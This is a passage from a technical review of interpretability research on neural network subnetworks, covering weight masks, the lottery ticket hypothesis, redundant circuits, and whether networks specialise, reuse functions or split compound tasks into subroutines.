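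A larger network is more likely to contain a subnetwork that happens to perform a given function, because each added weight doubles the number of possible masks. Suppose one subnetwork in a trillion performs the function. A network with 30 weights has about a billion subnetworks, so it probably contains none that work. A network with 50 weights has about 10^15, so it should contain around a thousand. In line with this argument, Ramanujan and colleagues got the best accuracy when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most ways to choose them. Accuracy also improved when they chose the same number of weights from a wider network.

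Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, turned this intuition into a theorem. The target is a network F with d inputs, l layers and n neurons in each hidden layer, and its neurons replace negative values with zero. F must satisfy two conditions. No layer's weight matrix may lengthen a vector (its operator norm is at most 1), and no single weight may exceed 1/√k in absolute value, where k is the number of inputs to that layer. The random network G has the same kind of neurons and 2l layers, with weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Choose an acceptable error ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ, both between 0 and 1. If the width of G is a sufficiently large polynomial in d, n, l, 1/ε and log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a binary mask m for which

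|G_m(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every input x of length at most 1

Here G_m is the network G with the mask applied. The number of weights the mask needs to keep is only a constant multiple of the number in F.

The proof builds F one weight at a time. Suppose F multiplies an input by 0.3. In G, the same input can travel along many two-step paths, each with two random weights, and a path whose weights multiply to about 0.3 can replace the weight in F. The neuron in the middle blocks negative values, so one path has to handle positive inputs and another negative ones. A path for positive inputs needs two positive weights, and about 0.6% of random paths have these and a product between 0.29 and 0.31. Among 1,000 paths, the chance of at least one such path is about 99.8%. The mask keeps one suitable path of each kind and deletes the rest. Each layer of F needs two layers of G, which is why G is twice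 as deep.

The theorem guarantees that a good mask exists, but not that a search will find it. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask in every case. But the experiments with random networks show that gradient descent often finds a good one. So a subnetwork that performs its target function is not enough to show that training put the function there. The risk of mistaking a created function for a learned one is greatest when the function is simple and the network is large, as in most searches for a single function. One way to check is to repeat the search on an untrained network with the same architecture, as Lepori and colleagues do.

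Masks over whole neurons are less likely to create a function that the trained network didn't have. Malach and colleagues prove that choosing neurons in a random network with one hidden layer is no more powerful than leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output weights, a method that cannot efficiently approximate a single ordinary neuron. Masks over single weights can do this, so the weight-level search favoured by Csordás and colleagues can also more easily create a function instead of finding one.

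### Three checks on trained networks

Csordás and colleagues knew of Zhou and colleagues' results and gave several reasons why their own masks should be less likely to create a function. One is that training has already tuned the base model to the task, so the easiest way to lower the loss should be to keep the weights that perform it. This is plausible but needs evidence. Another is that masks over random networks did worse on harder tasks. This argument is weak, because Ramanujan and colleagues got good results on ImageNet by using a large enough network.

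One check is the repeated search on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, which gave a mean IoU of 93.26%. This is hard to explain by chance, since two random masks that each keep a fraction p of the weights have an expected IoU of roughly p / (2 − p), or 5% if they keep a tenth of the weights and 33% if they keep half. The result rules out masks that mostly reflect random draws during the search, but both searches could still have created the same function, because they used the same frozen weights and started with the same keep probabilities.

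In a more direct test of whether a mask creates a function, Csordás and colleagues masked only about half of a network's layers and left the others complete. If masking had given the early layers a new way of encoding their results, the unmasked later layers should have been unable to use those results. They tried this with a transformer, recurrent networks, feedforward networks and an image classifier, masking either the early or the late layers. In almost every case, accuracy fell only a little.

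The exception was a feedforward network with four layers of 2,000 neurons, which learned to add two separate pairs of numbers. When Csordás and colleagues masked its early layers, accuracy fell sharply but stayed well above chance. A version with layers of 800 neurons behaved normally. They suspect that the large network combined several redundant pathways, and that the mask removed the first half of some of them, leaving later halves that produced errors.

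This check makes it unlikely that the mask replaced the network's method with an entirely different one, but it only tests whether the two halves remain compatible. A mask could change how the early layers compute a result and still pass, as long as the result reaches the later layers in a form they can use. Compatibility also doesn't show that the full network relies on the selected weights when it performs the function, and the inverted mask is a better test of that.

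Because their method so often found no sharing, Csordás and colleagues also had to show that it could detect sharing. They took a feedforward network that adds two pairs of numbers and copied the input and output weights for one pair over those for the other, so that nothing in the hidden layers distinguished the two pairs. The masks for the two additions then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers, but not in the first and last layers, which held identical but separate copies of the weights. The method can therefore detect sharing, but this was an extreme case in which the two computations were exactly the same. The test does not show how well the method detects partial sharing, or whether a mask creates a function rather than finding one. Researchers can also calibrate a search by testing it on networks with known, hand-built circuits.

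### Several subnetworks for one function

A subnetwork that passes these tests may be one of many that do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation of a network's behaviour, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

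They first tested every circuit in this network, where a circuit is a set of neurons and the connections between them, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Several readings are possible because activations are numbers and gates have only two values. Suppose a neuron gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if everything above 0.5 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5.

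Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when the activations were altered. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one.

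These counts exaggerate the number of separate mechanisms. The 85 circuits include every perfect circuit, not just the smallest ones, so two of them may differ by a single unimportant connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, so it is an easy test to pass. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

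Méloux and colleagues point out that whether this matters depends on the purpose. One explanation that works may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control a network, but someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer needs a reason to prefer that explanation to the others. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not settle which explanation to prefer.

Language models are too large for exhaustive searches, but researchers can look for a second subnetwork that avoids the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained Gumbel-sigmoid masks over the roughly 32,500 connections between components of GPT-2. They then searched again with a penalty on every connection the first mask had kept. On the task with Anna and Tom, they found two subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time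 with everything else set to zero. The two subnetworks shared only 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1%. The same procedure found pairs with little overlap on eight other benchmark tasks.

Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but it is roughly twice the 46 or so connections that two random masks of these sizes would share. They also ran 20 searches from different random starting points, without the penalty. Only 20 connections appeared in all 20 masks, and 6,560 appeared in at least one. Random masks of the same size would have covered about 15,000 connections and almost certainly had none common to all 20, so the subnetworks are far from independent, even though they vary greatly.

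Each of the two subnetworks appears necessary as well as sufficient, which is another sign that they share a core. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed either one, the rest of the model chose the right name only about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The remaining model still contained more than nine-tenths of the other subnetwork, which could do the task perfectly on its own. Either both subnetworks depend on some of the 96 connections they share, or the thousands of other connections interfere.

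Chen, Jin and colleagues found eleven connections that recurred across their searches. These gave over 90% accuracy on their own, and three of them gave 86.7%. When the researchers excluded those three from the search, they found no subnetwork above 80%. They still deny that any connection is indispensable, because the full model performs almost as well with any one of the three removed. When they split the task by the order of the names, they also found accurate subnetworks for each half that used none of the three. This is good evidence against a single mechanism for every sentence, but the three connections look hard to avoid in a subnetwork that handles the whole task.

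The mask may also have created the function of the three-connection subnetwork. This subnetwork runs from the input through the first block of neurons to one attention head, and then to the output. A head normally compares tokens to decide which to read, but this subnetwork leaves out the inputs to that comparison, so the head should weigh all earlier tokens equally. One name occurs twice in the sentence and the other once. The head could therefore score well just by making whichever token it reads most often a less likely output, and the full model need not work this way.

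Subnetworks can look different and still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and must answer "D". They searched for circuits separately with rare, moderately common and very common words, three times for each condition, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for different kinds of words had different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences alone do not show that the models have a special mechanism for rare words.

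However, the connections specific to one kind of word also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of words also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues argue that the model has redundant routes and that small differences in the examples determine which ones a search keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished them. Their main results don't rule out an advantage of one or two percentage points for a particular kind of word, and they did not look inside individual components.

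They also found that a common testing shortcut hides the problem. Many studies select particular connections but then evaluate the circuit with every outgoing connection of the selected components restored. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with running only the selected connections.

Some of the variation comes from the search methods. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a component's importance score varies from input to input even when researchers calculate it exactly. A method that averages these scores and then applies a cutoff can turn small fluctuations into visibly different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a scoring method that produced more stable circuits when the examples changed, and these circuits reproduced the model's behaviour with comparable accuracy. Better methods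 may therefore remove some of the disagreement, but not the part caused by real redundancy in the model.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits obtained through different but defensible choices of analysis were not functionally equivalent. This is compatible with the result from Makou and colleagues, who kept the method fixed and varied the words. Researchers who obtain two different circuits still have to test whether each can perform the other's function.

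Researchers can count the alternatives exactly when the group of neurons is small. Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as one that requires the model to identify Simba before it can give the answer, the villain Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question about Simba often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 for each question in three models with between 1 and 2 billion weights. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the line between slight and stronger preferences after looking at some of the data, so this difference needs confirmation.

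Networks trained in the same way can also differ in how they carry out a function. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all tracked perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of neurons that reliably carried this information contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In a language model, the corresponding set of attention heads grew from two to three and then shrank back to two during the second half of training. A result from one trained network may therefore not hold for another with the same behaviour, or for the same network later in training.

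Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This filters out connections selected by chance, but it can also discard real parts of the mechanism. If a network has three interchangeable paths and each appears in a third of the runs, the rule excludes all three.

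## Whether networks separate functions and reuse them

Csordás and colleagues used their masks to test ordinary networks for specialisation, where masks for different functions should have little in common, and for reuse, where masks for two instances of the same function should be nearly identical. Two functions may also share weights just because they use the same inputs or outputs, so in their first two experiments they gave the functions shared inputs and outputs when testing for specialisation and separate ones when testing for reuse.

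### Addition and multiplication

In the first experiment, the network receives two two-digit numbers and a signal to add or multiply them, and has to return the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same input and output neurons, which encourages them to share weights. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a feedforward network until both were almost perfectly accurate. They then froze the weights and trained one mask on addition and another on multiplication.

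In both networks, the masks overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers between them. So the networks separate the two calculations to some extent, although nothing forces them to. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which by itself keeps the IoU low. Accuracy after removing each operation's weights is easier to interpret:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
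|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | multiplication | 1% | 2% |

Guessing gives 1% accuracy. The feedforward network can still do most multiplication after the addition weights are removed, but it mostly fails at addition without the multiplication weights, so addition must depend on many weights that multiplication also uses. The LSTM fails at each operation when the other's weights are removed. But the removed weights include input and output weights that both operations need, so the low scores don't show that the operations are entangled in the hidden layers.

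The errors also differ between the networks. When Csordás and colleagues kept only the weights for one operation and requested the other, the feedforward network still performed the operation whose weights remained. The LSTM tended to give numbers that were neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations are less separate. They conclude that networks have some tendency to specialise, but that the separation may be too weak to stop training on one operation from damaging the other.

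### The same addition learned twice

The second experiment tests reuse. The network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and has to return a + b and c + d, again modulo 100. Each pair has its own input and output neurons, which discourages sharing. But both sums follow the same rule and the numbers come from the same distribution, so the network could use one adder for both pairs.

A feedforward network can't use one adder for two sums at once, so Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time and set the other to zero. An LSTM could add the pairs one after the other. They tested the LSTM with both pairs present throughout, and with the first pair for three steps followed by the second pair for three. The table shows the effect of removing the weights for the first pair. For the last three rows, they removed these weights only from the hidden layers and gave the input and output layers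 a mask trained on both sums.

| Network | Weights removed from | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | all layers | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, pairs together | all layers | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | all layers | 4% | 96% |
| Feedforward | hidden layers | 7% | 62% |
| LSTM, pairs together | hidden layers | 16% | 97% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | hidden layers | 25% | 94% |

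The LSTM that received one pair at a time gives the clearest evidence against reuse, because it learned the same function twice, in largely separate weights. Although it never had to add both pairs at once, it lost nearly all its ability to add the first pair and almost none of its ability to add the second.

However, when Csordás and colleagues removed the first pair's weights from the hidden layers and left the input and output layers unmasked, accuracy stayed at around 90% on both pairs. The hidden layers therefore contain routes for adding the first pair besides the one the mask found. These backup routes seem to depend on connections in the outer layers that the mask for the full task discards as unnecessary, since the network fails on the first pair when that mask is in place. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks that can each solve the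 problem, but say the cause remains unclear.

The hidden part of the subnetwork for the first pair is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The evidence against reuse is also incomplete, because the leftover hidden weights can add both pairs, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether they do so with one shared adder or another two separate adders.

Together, the two experiments suggest that how much two functions share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on what they compute. Addition and multiplication shared many weights when they used the same inputs and outputs, while two additions with separate inputs and outputs shared few. For efficient learning, a network should instead reuse weights for the same function and keep different functions separate.

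### New tasks beside old ones

Networks might share more if they learned tasks in sequence and could build on what they had already learned. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network on eleven versions of MNIST, each with a different fixed shuffle applied to the pixels of every image. For each new version, a new first layer could undo the shuffle, since the later layers already recognise digits. Ideally, every task after the first would therefore reuse all the weights in those later layers.

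They trained the weights and a mask together on one version, froze the weights that the mask had kept, and gave the rest new random values before the next version. They always reset the whole first layer, so that earlier tasks could not use up the weights needed to undo a new shuffle. Even so, the network shared less than 20% of the weights while it had free weights left. Sharing rose only when these ran out, first in the output layer, which is the smallest.

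They then started the masks with a keep probability of about 0.88 for weights from earlier tasks and 0.27 for free ones. Sharing in the later layers increased substantially, so the network could learn to reuse old weights when the starting probabilities favoured them. The original set-up may also have favoured new weights, because training could adjust both the value and the mask entry of a free weight, but only the mask entry of a frozen one. Favouring reuse in this way requires knowing in advance which tasks have something in common.

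### Commands in new combinations

SCAN is a dataset of short commands that a network translates into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In the "add jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only by itself, along with other verbs in many combinations, and the test set contains combinations with "jump". Ordinary networks do badly on the test set. They may have learned the right rules without learning that "jump" works like the other verbs, or they may not have learned rules at all.

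To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on commands of every kind, so that both could handle "jump twice". They then trained a mask on only the training portion of the split. If the network has one part for "jump" and another for "twice", the mask should keep both, because "jump" alone requires the first and "walk twice" requires the second. The masked network should then still handle "jump twice". If accuracy falls, they argue, the network must have been using weights specific to that combination.

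Accuracy fell substantially in both networks, but it was much higher with masks trained on all the commands. In the LSTM, the search removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the JUMP action. Csordás and colleagues infer that the network had learned to recognise the patterns in which JUMP is the right output, rather than learning a rule that applies to any verb.

But redundancy could produce the same result. Suppose ten neurons add to the output layer's preference for JUMP whenever "jump" occurs in a command. Five may be enough when the command is just "jump", so the mask deletes the connections from the other five. In a longer command, other actions compete more strongly and five may be too few. The masked network then fails on "jump twice", although all ten neurons did the same job in every command and none was specific to a combination. A network may also have both a general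 rule and a shortcut for "jump" alone, and the penalty on size would favour whichever uses fewer weights.

The experiment shows that a small part of the network sufficient for the training half is not sufficient for the test half. It does not show that the full network has no reusable rule. Masks trained on all the commands don't show whether it has one either, because their training data included the combinations with "jump", which favoured keeping the redundant weights.

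A better test would delete only the weights that the mask discarded and compare how much performance drops on "jump twice" and "walk twice". If the weights are specific to combinations with "jump", only performance on "jump twice" should drop. Csordás and colleagues used inverted masks on arithmetic but not on SCAN. Makou and colleagues ran a similar test on language models and found that connections that looked specific to rare or common words also helped with other words. They found the same pattern in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement. Their results concern different models and tasks, but they show how a search can make a shared mechanism look specialised.

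Kumon and Yanaka instead trained the mask for their translation model on the new combinations. This search can find a rule-based part that a mask trained on the training half would delete, but it also has more opportunity to create a part that the model didn't already have.

Csordás and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the Mathematics Dataset, which contains school-level problems written as text and sorted by difficulty. They trained a separate transformer on each of five kinds of problem, using all levels of difficulty: addition and subtraction, linear equations, differentiation, sorting, and collecting the terms of a polynomial. They then trained a mask on the easy problems and tested the masked network on the hard ones, where accuracy consistently fell.

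The redundancy objection applies here too. Hard problems can also require more of the same mechanism, for instance when they involve longer numbers, and a mask may remove capacity that easy problems never use. The size of the fall is also hard to interpret, because the hard sets may include some easy problems, which the masked network can still solve.

### Weights for one image class

Image classifiers should be especially likely to share features between classes, since edges, textures and shapes help to identify many kinds of object. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all the classes and ten more masks, each with a different class left out. They kept the output layer the same throughout, so any drop in performance had to come from the earlier layers, which detect features.

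In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percentage points, while the other classes lost little. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% accuracy on the full task, the relative fall approached 100%. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, made the simple network depend more on class-specific weights.

The errors give some idea of which features remained. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network often misclassified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Removing the weights specific to cats improved performance on dogs, and vice versa.

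These results show that the network can handle nine classes without many of the weights that help with the tenth, but those weights may also serve other classes. When the mask's training images contain no aeroplanes, raising the aeroplane score can only cause mistakes, so the search favours deleting a weight that raises it, even if that weight is slightly useful for other classes. This may exaggerate the specialisation, though it is unlikely to explain all of such a large and selective loss.

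### What makes a network specialise

Béna and Goodman tested which conditions led to specialisation in their two-module network, where wiring alone had little effect. The modules specialised less when the two digits were correlated, since recognising one digit then helped to predict the other. They specialised more when they had few neurons, few connections between them, or separate inputs. When both modules received both digits, specialisation depended mainly on module size, and appeared when a single module became too small to recognise both.

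This is compatible with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that small networks share more weights between functions, because the two studies measure different things. Béna and Goodman's large modules each had enough capacity to recognise both digits, so the network held duplicates, and shrinking the modules forced them to divide the task between them. Csordás and colleagues measured whether two functions use the same weights, which becomes more likely when weights are scarce. Both results are consistent with the idea that spare capacity lets a network keep duplicates.

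Specialisation in Béna and Goodman's network also changed while the network processed a single input. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation fell as soon as they began to communicate. If the digits were noisy, it kept falling, because each step brought new information to exchange. A mask selects one fixed set of weights for the whole process, so it would not show these changes.

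The choice of measure also affects when a network appears specialised. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) trained masks that kept 5% of the weights, and counted how many of these weights lay in the module that received the relevant digit. This count rose substantially once Q, the measure of modular wiring, reached about 0.4. Two other measures of specialisation, based on activations and on retraining the output, began to rise only above 0.49, near Q's maximum. All three rose with Q, but a researcher who used only masks would have reported specialisation at a much weaker degree of separation.

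A penalty on connections can produce specialisation in a network designed without modules. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) trained one feedforward network to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same pair of binary numbers. Training included a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to almost zero. The researchers then deleted each weight in turn to measure its effect on each task. They defined the part for a task as the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects on it, leaving out those with practically no effect.

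The penalty made these parts smaller and more selective, especially near the output. On a measure that rises as a weight's importance is concentrated on fewer tasks, the deepest hidden layer scored 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer remained largely shared. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks them without removing them, had a much weaker effect. Since each task has its own outputs, the difference between layers is consistent with the view that sharing follows inputs and outputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that scoring weights one at a time can miss redundant pathways. Their accuracy measure also counts individual binary digits, so a part can score well without getting many whole answers right.

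Designers can also build separate modules, but this does not guarantee that each one learns a useful function. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) analysed simplified linear networks mathematically and found that specialisation is difficult even there. However, they also argue that networks need modular architectures to generalise systematically.

### Why reuse may be hard to learn

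Csordás and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to reuse is routing, or getting data to a shared part and sending the result where it is needed. In their example of a × b and (c + d) × e, a single multiplier would have to take its first number either directly from the input or from an adder, so both sources would have to represent numbers in the same way. But an ordinary network can move data only through its weights, which nearly always transform it. Csordás and colleagues found that networks rarely learn the special weight structure needed to move a number without changing its representation. Learning a second multiplier that fits the other representation may be easier.

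A recombination experiment by Shi and colleagues fits this explanation. They took the parts for addition and multiplication from their network, used the first to compute a + b, rounded its outputs to zeros and ones, and fed the result with a into the second. Without retraining, this computed a(a + b) at least as accurately as the full network when the penalty was strong. They also computed a² and ab separately and added them, which worked almost as well. The parts were reusable, but the researchers passed the results between them themselves, converting the intermediate result back into the format of the original inputs.

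*Block-Operations* (2024) tested whether a network would reuse an adder if routing numbers to it were easier. Dietz and Klakow divided the network's activations into blocks and added a component that can copy a whole block unchanged to another position. The task was to add one of two pairs of single-digit numbers, modulo 10. Training covered every combination for the first pair, but in the second pair one number was always between 0 and 4 and the other between 5 and 9. A network that used one adder for both pairs should handle the combinations missing from the second.

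Ordinary feedforward networks of every size scored 0% on the missing sums, although guessing gives 10%. The restricted training is misleading because, for any given first number, the answers to the missing sums never occur with that number in training. Networks with the routing component averaged 20.5%, and 25 of 240 training runs reached 100%. In the best configurations, 9 of 12 runs did. This supports the routing explanation, since only networks with the component achieved complete reuse. However, most of their runs failed, so a network that can route data easily may still not learn to do so.

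In another of their tasks, networks learned to apply a rule to five variables exactly twice. The best ordinary networks could then perfectly apply it four, six or eight times, but scored 19% on odd numbers of applications. These networks had apparently learned the double step as a single operation. The best networks with the routing component scored 100% on both even and odd numbers.

### Reuse in transformers

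Csordás and colleagues point out that attention helps with the routing problem only within a layer. A transformer can compute a × b + c × d with one multiplier, applied at two token positions in the same layer. For a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it takes place in a later layer, which has its own weights. Even an otherwise ideal network would have to learn multiplication again there. This limit is stricter than the one in the double-addition experiment, where the networks could have shared an adder but did not.

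*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) shows what this means for factual knowledge. To complete "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to look up the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Kohli and colleagues trained small transformers on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combined two of them, but left 5% of the facts out of those questions. They then asked the models questions that combined the facts they had left out.

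Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers both failed completely on the new questions. The eight-layer model's activations showed that it often found the intermediate answer but could not complete the second lookup. Its early layers held the facts, and nothing in training had required it to store the held-out ones again in later layers. When Kohli and colleagues ran the same four layers twice, the model learned to answer the new questions, but only after long training. It used no more computation than the eight-layer model, so it probably succeeded because both lookups could use the same stored facts.

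Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the number of layers ordinary transformers needed grew in proportion to the number of lookups, while the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

Applying the same layers repeatedly does not always let a network reuse the functions it has learned. In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) trained networks to apply up to five functions to a symbol in sequence, then tested them with nine or ten. Transformers with shared layers scored 12% to 13%, no better than guessing among the eight symbols. An LSTM, which also uses the same weights at every step, scored 100% when the functions were listed in the order of use but 22% when they were listed in reverse, so its ability to reuse them depended on the input order. They then gave the transformer a gate that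 can leave a token unchanged until it needs processing, and a form of attention that favours the nearest match. With both additions, it scored 100% in either order. It also reached 98% on nested arithmetic deeper than any in its training data.

A language model can also reuse its weights by writing down an intermediate answer, because it then runs the whole network again to produce the next token. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) studied transformers trained to write out such steps, and describes the mechanism behind their generalisation as essentially reuse of the model's weights. The limit that Kohli and colleagues found therefore applies to reasoning within a single pass through an ordinary transformer, and is less informative about models that reason in text.

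Shared weights can also take on different roles. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes a transformer that uses the same layers to update two internal states while solving puzzles. One state came to hold something like a proposed solution, while local details remained uncertain in the other. This division appeared when the model had information about which state it was updating, and nearly vanished when the inputs to both states were treated the same way. Comparing weight masks could miss such specialisation entirely, since both roles use the same weights.

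For larger models trained on ordinary data, the evidence is mixed. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models with 7 to 12 billion weights the same tasks in text and as images, such as counting the bananas in a list or a picture. On average, the two versions shared only 18% of their important components. This resembles the duplicate adders on a larger scale, but performance hardly changed when they took the components that process the question in one version and used them in the other. The same was true of the components that produce the answer. Either the models hold equivalent copies, or the search picked different members of one redundant group.

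The components that process the picture or list were not interchangeable. The models' representations of images became similar to those of text only in later layers, too late for much of the subsequent processing to use them. Copying the later image representations into earlier layers closed about a third of the gap in accuracy between images and text. One would expect this if a component can process data from two sources only when both are in the same format.

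Other work gives more direct evidence of reuse. Researchers have used circuit probing to find a variable that a network shares between tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of their study, one pattern of activity responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The same pattern appears when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet. The model thus uses the same piece of arithmetic in several contexts, though this does not establish that it produces the pattern through the same weights each time.

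## Whether networks split a compound task into subroutines

In the arithmetic experiments, training supplied a separate correct answer for each function, but a compound task gives feedback only on the final result. For example, a network trained to recognise pictures in which one shape lies inside another and touches it gets no feedback on which of the two conditions it got wrong. Lepori and colleagues tested whether networks still develop a separate part for each condition, which they call a subroutine.

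### One puzzle with two conditions

For the rule "inside and in contact", each puzzle has three pictures that satisfy both conditions and one that doesn't. Lepori and colleagues trained a base model to pick the odd one out, then froze its weights and used continuous sparsification to train a mask for "inside" alone. They could then test both the subnetwork selected by the mask and the ablated model, which is the base model with that subnetwork removed.

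They ran both on two kinds of puzzle. In an "inside" puzzle, the shapes in the odd picture touch, but neither is inside the other. In a "contact" puzzle, one shape in the odd picture is inside the other without touching it. The score is accuracy on inside puzzles minus accuracy on contact puzzles.

| Base model | Subnetwork for "inside" | Model without that subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Has separate checks | positive: finds missing "inside", misses missing contact | negative: misses missing "inside", finds missing contact |
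| Stores one template | near zero: no part handles only "inside" | near zero: both kinds of puzzle suffer equally |

Suppose the subnetwork gets 95% of inside puzzles and 30% of contact puzzles right, where guessing gives 25%. Its score is the difference, +65 percentage points. If the ablated model gets 35% and 90%, its score is −55. Together, these scores would suggest that the base model has one part for "inside" and another that can check contact without it. The procedure is then repeated with a mask trained on "contact". The subnetwork's score should again be positive and the ablated model's negative, as long as the score is always accuracy on the condition the mask was trained on minus accuracy on the other.

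As with other inverted masks, the ablated model's score is stronger evidence than the subnetwork's, because the search optimises only the subnetwork. But an ablation score near zero is ambiguous. The network may use a template, it may have a backup copy of the "inside" check, or both checks may need the same early layers, for instance to find the outlines of the shapes.

### Results for images and grammar

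For the visual tasks, Lepori and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and Wide ResNet-50, a version with more channels. They also tried vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, but excluded them because they failed to learn the tasks. Each of the three visual rules combined two of "inside", "contact" and the number of shapes, giving Inside-Contact, Number-Inside and Number-Contact.

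The language experiments used BERT-Small, a reduced version of BERT, trained on two grammatical rules: agreement between a subject and its verb, as in "the cat sleeps", and agreement between a noun and a reflexive pronoun such as "himself". For each rule, one subroutine determines whether the noun is singular or plural, and the other determines whether the agreement is correct.

The 16 tests covered six subroutines in each of two visual architectures and four grammatical subroutines in BERT-Small. The subnetworks did significantly better on their own subroutine in all 16 tests, but the ablated models showed a significant difference in only 8. If none of the models had separable parts and every test were fair, about one of the 16 would be significant by chance at the 5% level used. Eight is far more than that, but too few to support a general rule that networks divide compound tasks into parts.

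Number-Contact was the mixed case. Its subnetworks behaved as expected, but the ablations did not consistently separate the two conditions, possibly because the conditions are not independent visual problems. To count shapes, a network has to distinguish two touching shapes from a single complicated one, so counting may depend on much of the same computation as detecting contact. Lepori and colleagues did not test this explanation. The quality of the base models also complicates the result. One of the ResNet-50 models reached only 75.9% on its compound task, and it is harder to find the parts of a rule in a model that hasn't fully learned it.

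Some ablations may also have failed because researchers looked for the parts at the wrong level. In networks with tanh, a function that squeezes each neuron's output into the range from −1 to 1, Saha and colleagues could separate two tasks only after transforming the axes. In networks with softplus, a smooth function that brings negative values close to zero, removing neurons was enough, with a dissociation score of 0.59. So whether an ablation finds separate parts can depend on a design choice unrelated to the tasks. Lepori and colleagues masked weights instead of neurons, which may reduce this problem but may not remove it.

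### The same search in untrained networks

A mask can create a function in a network with random weights, so the differences might come from the search rather than from training. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the search on untrained versions of ResNet-50 and BERT-Small and compared the results with those from the trained models. They did not run this control for Wide ResNet-50.

Most of the trained models differed significantly from the random ones, including all those trained on grammar. But three of the six visual results for ResNet-50 did not: the subroutines "inside" and "contact" in the Inside-Contact rule (labelled A and B in the study) and "number" in Number-Contact (labelled F). The control therefore gives no support for Inside-Contact, the rule that best illustrates the method, at least in ResNet-50. The trained network's results can't be distinguished from what masking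 can produce without any training, though this does not show that the network stores a template.

The other comparisons give the trained models an advantage, because Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of mask settings for each trained model and subroutine and chose the result that looked most separable. According to the study's appendix, they then reused these settings for the random models without a new search.

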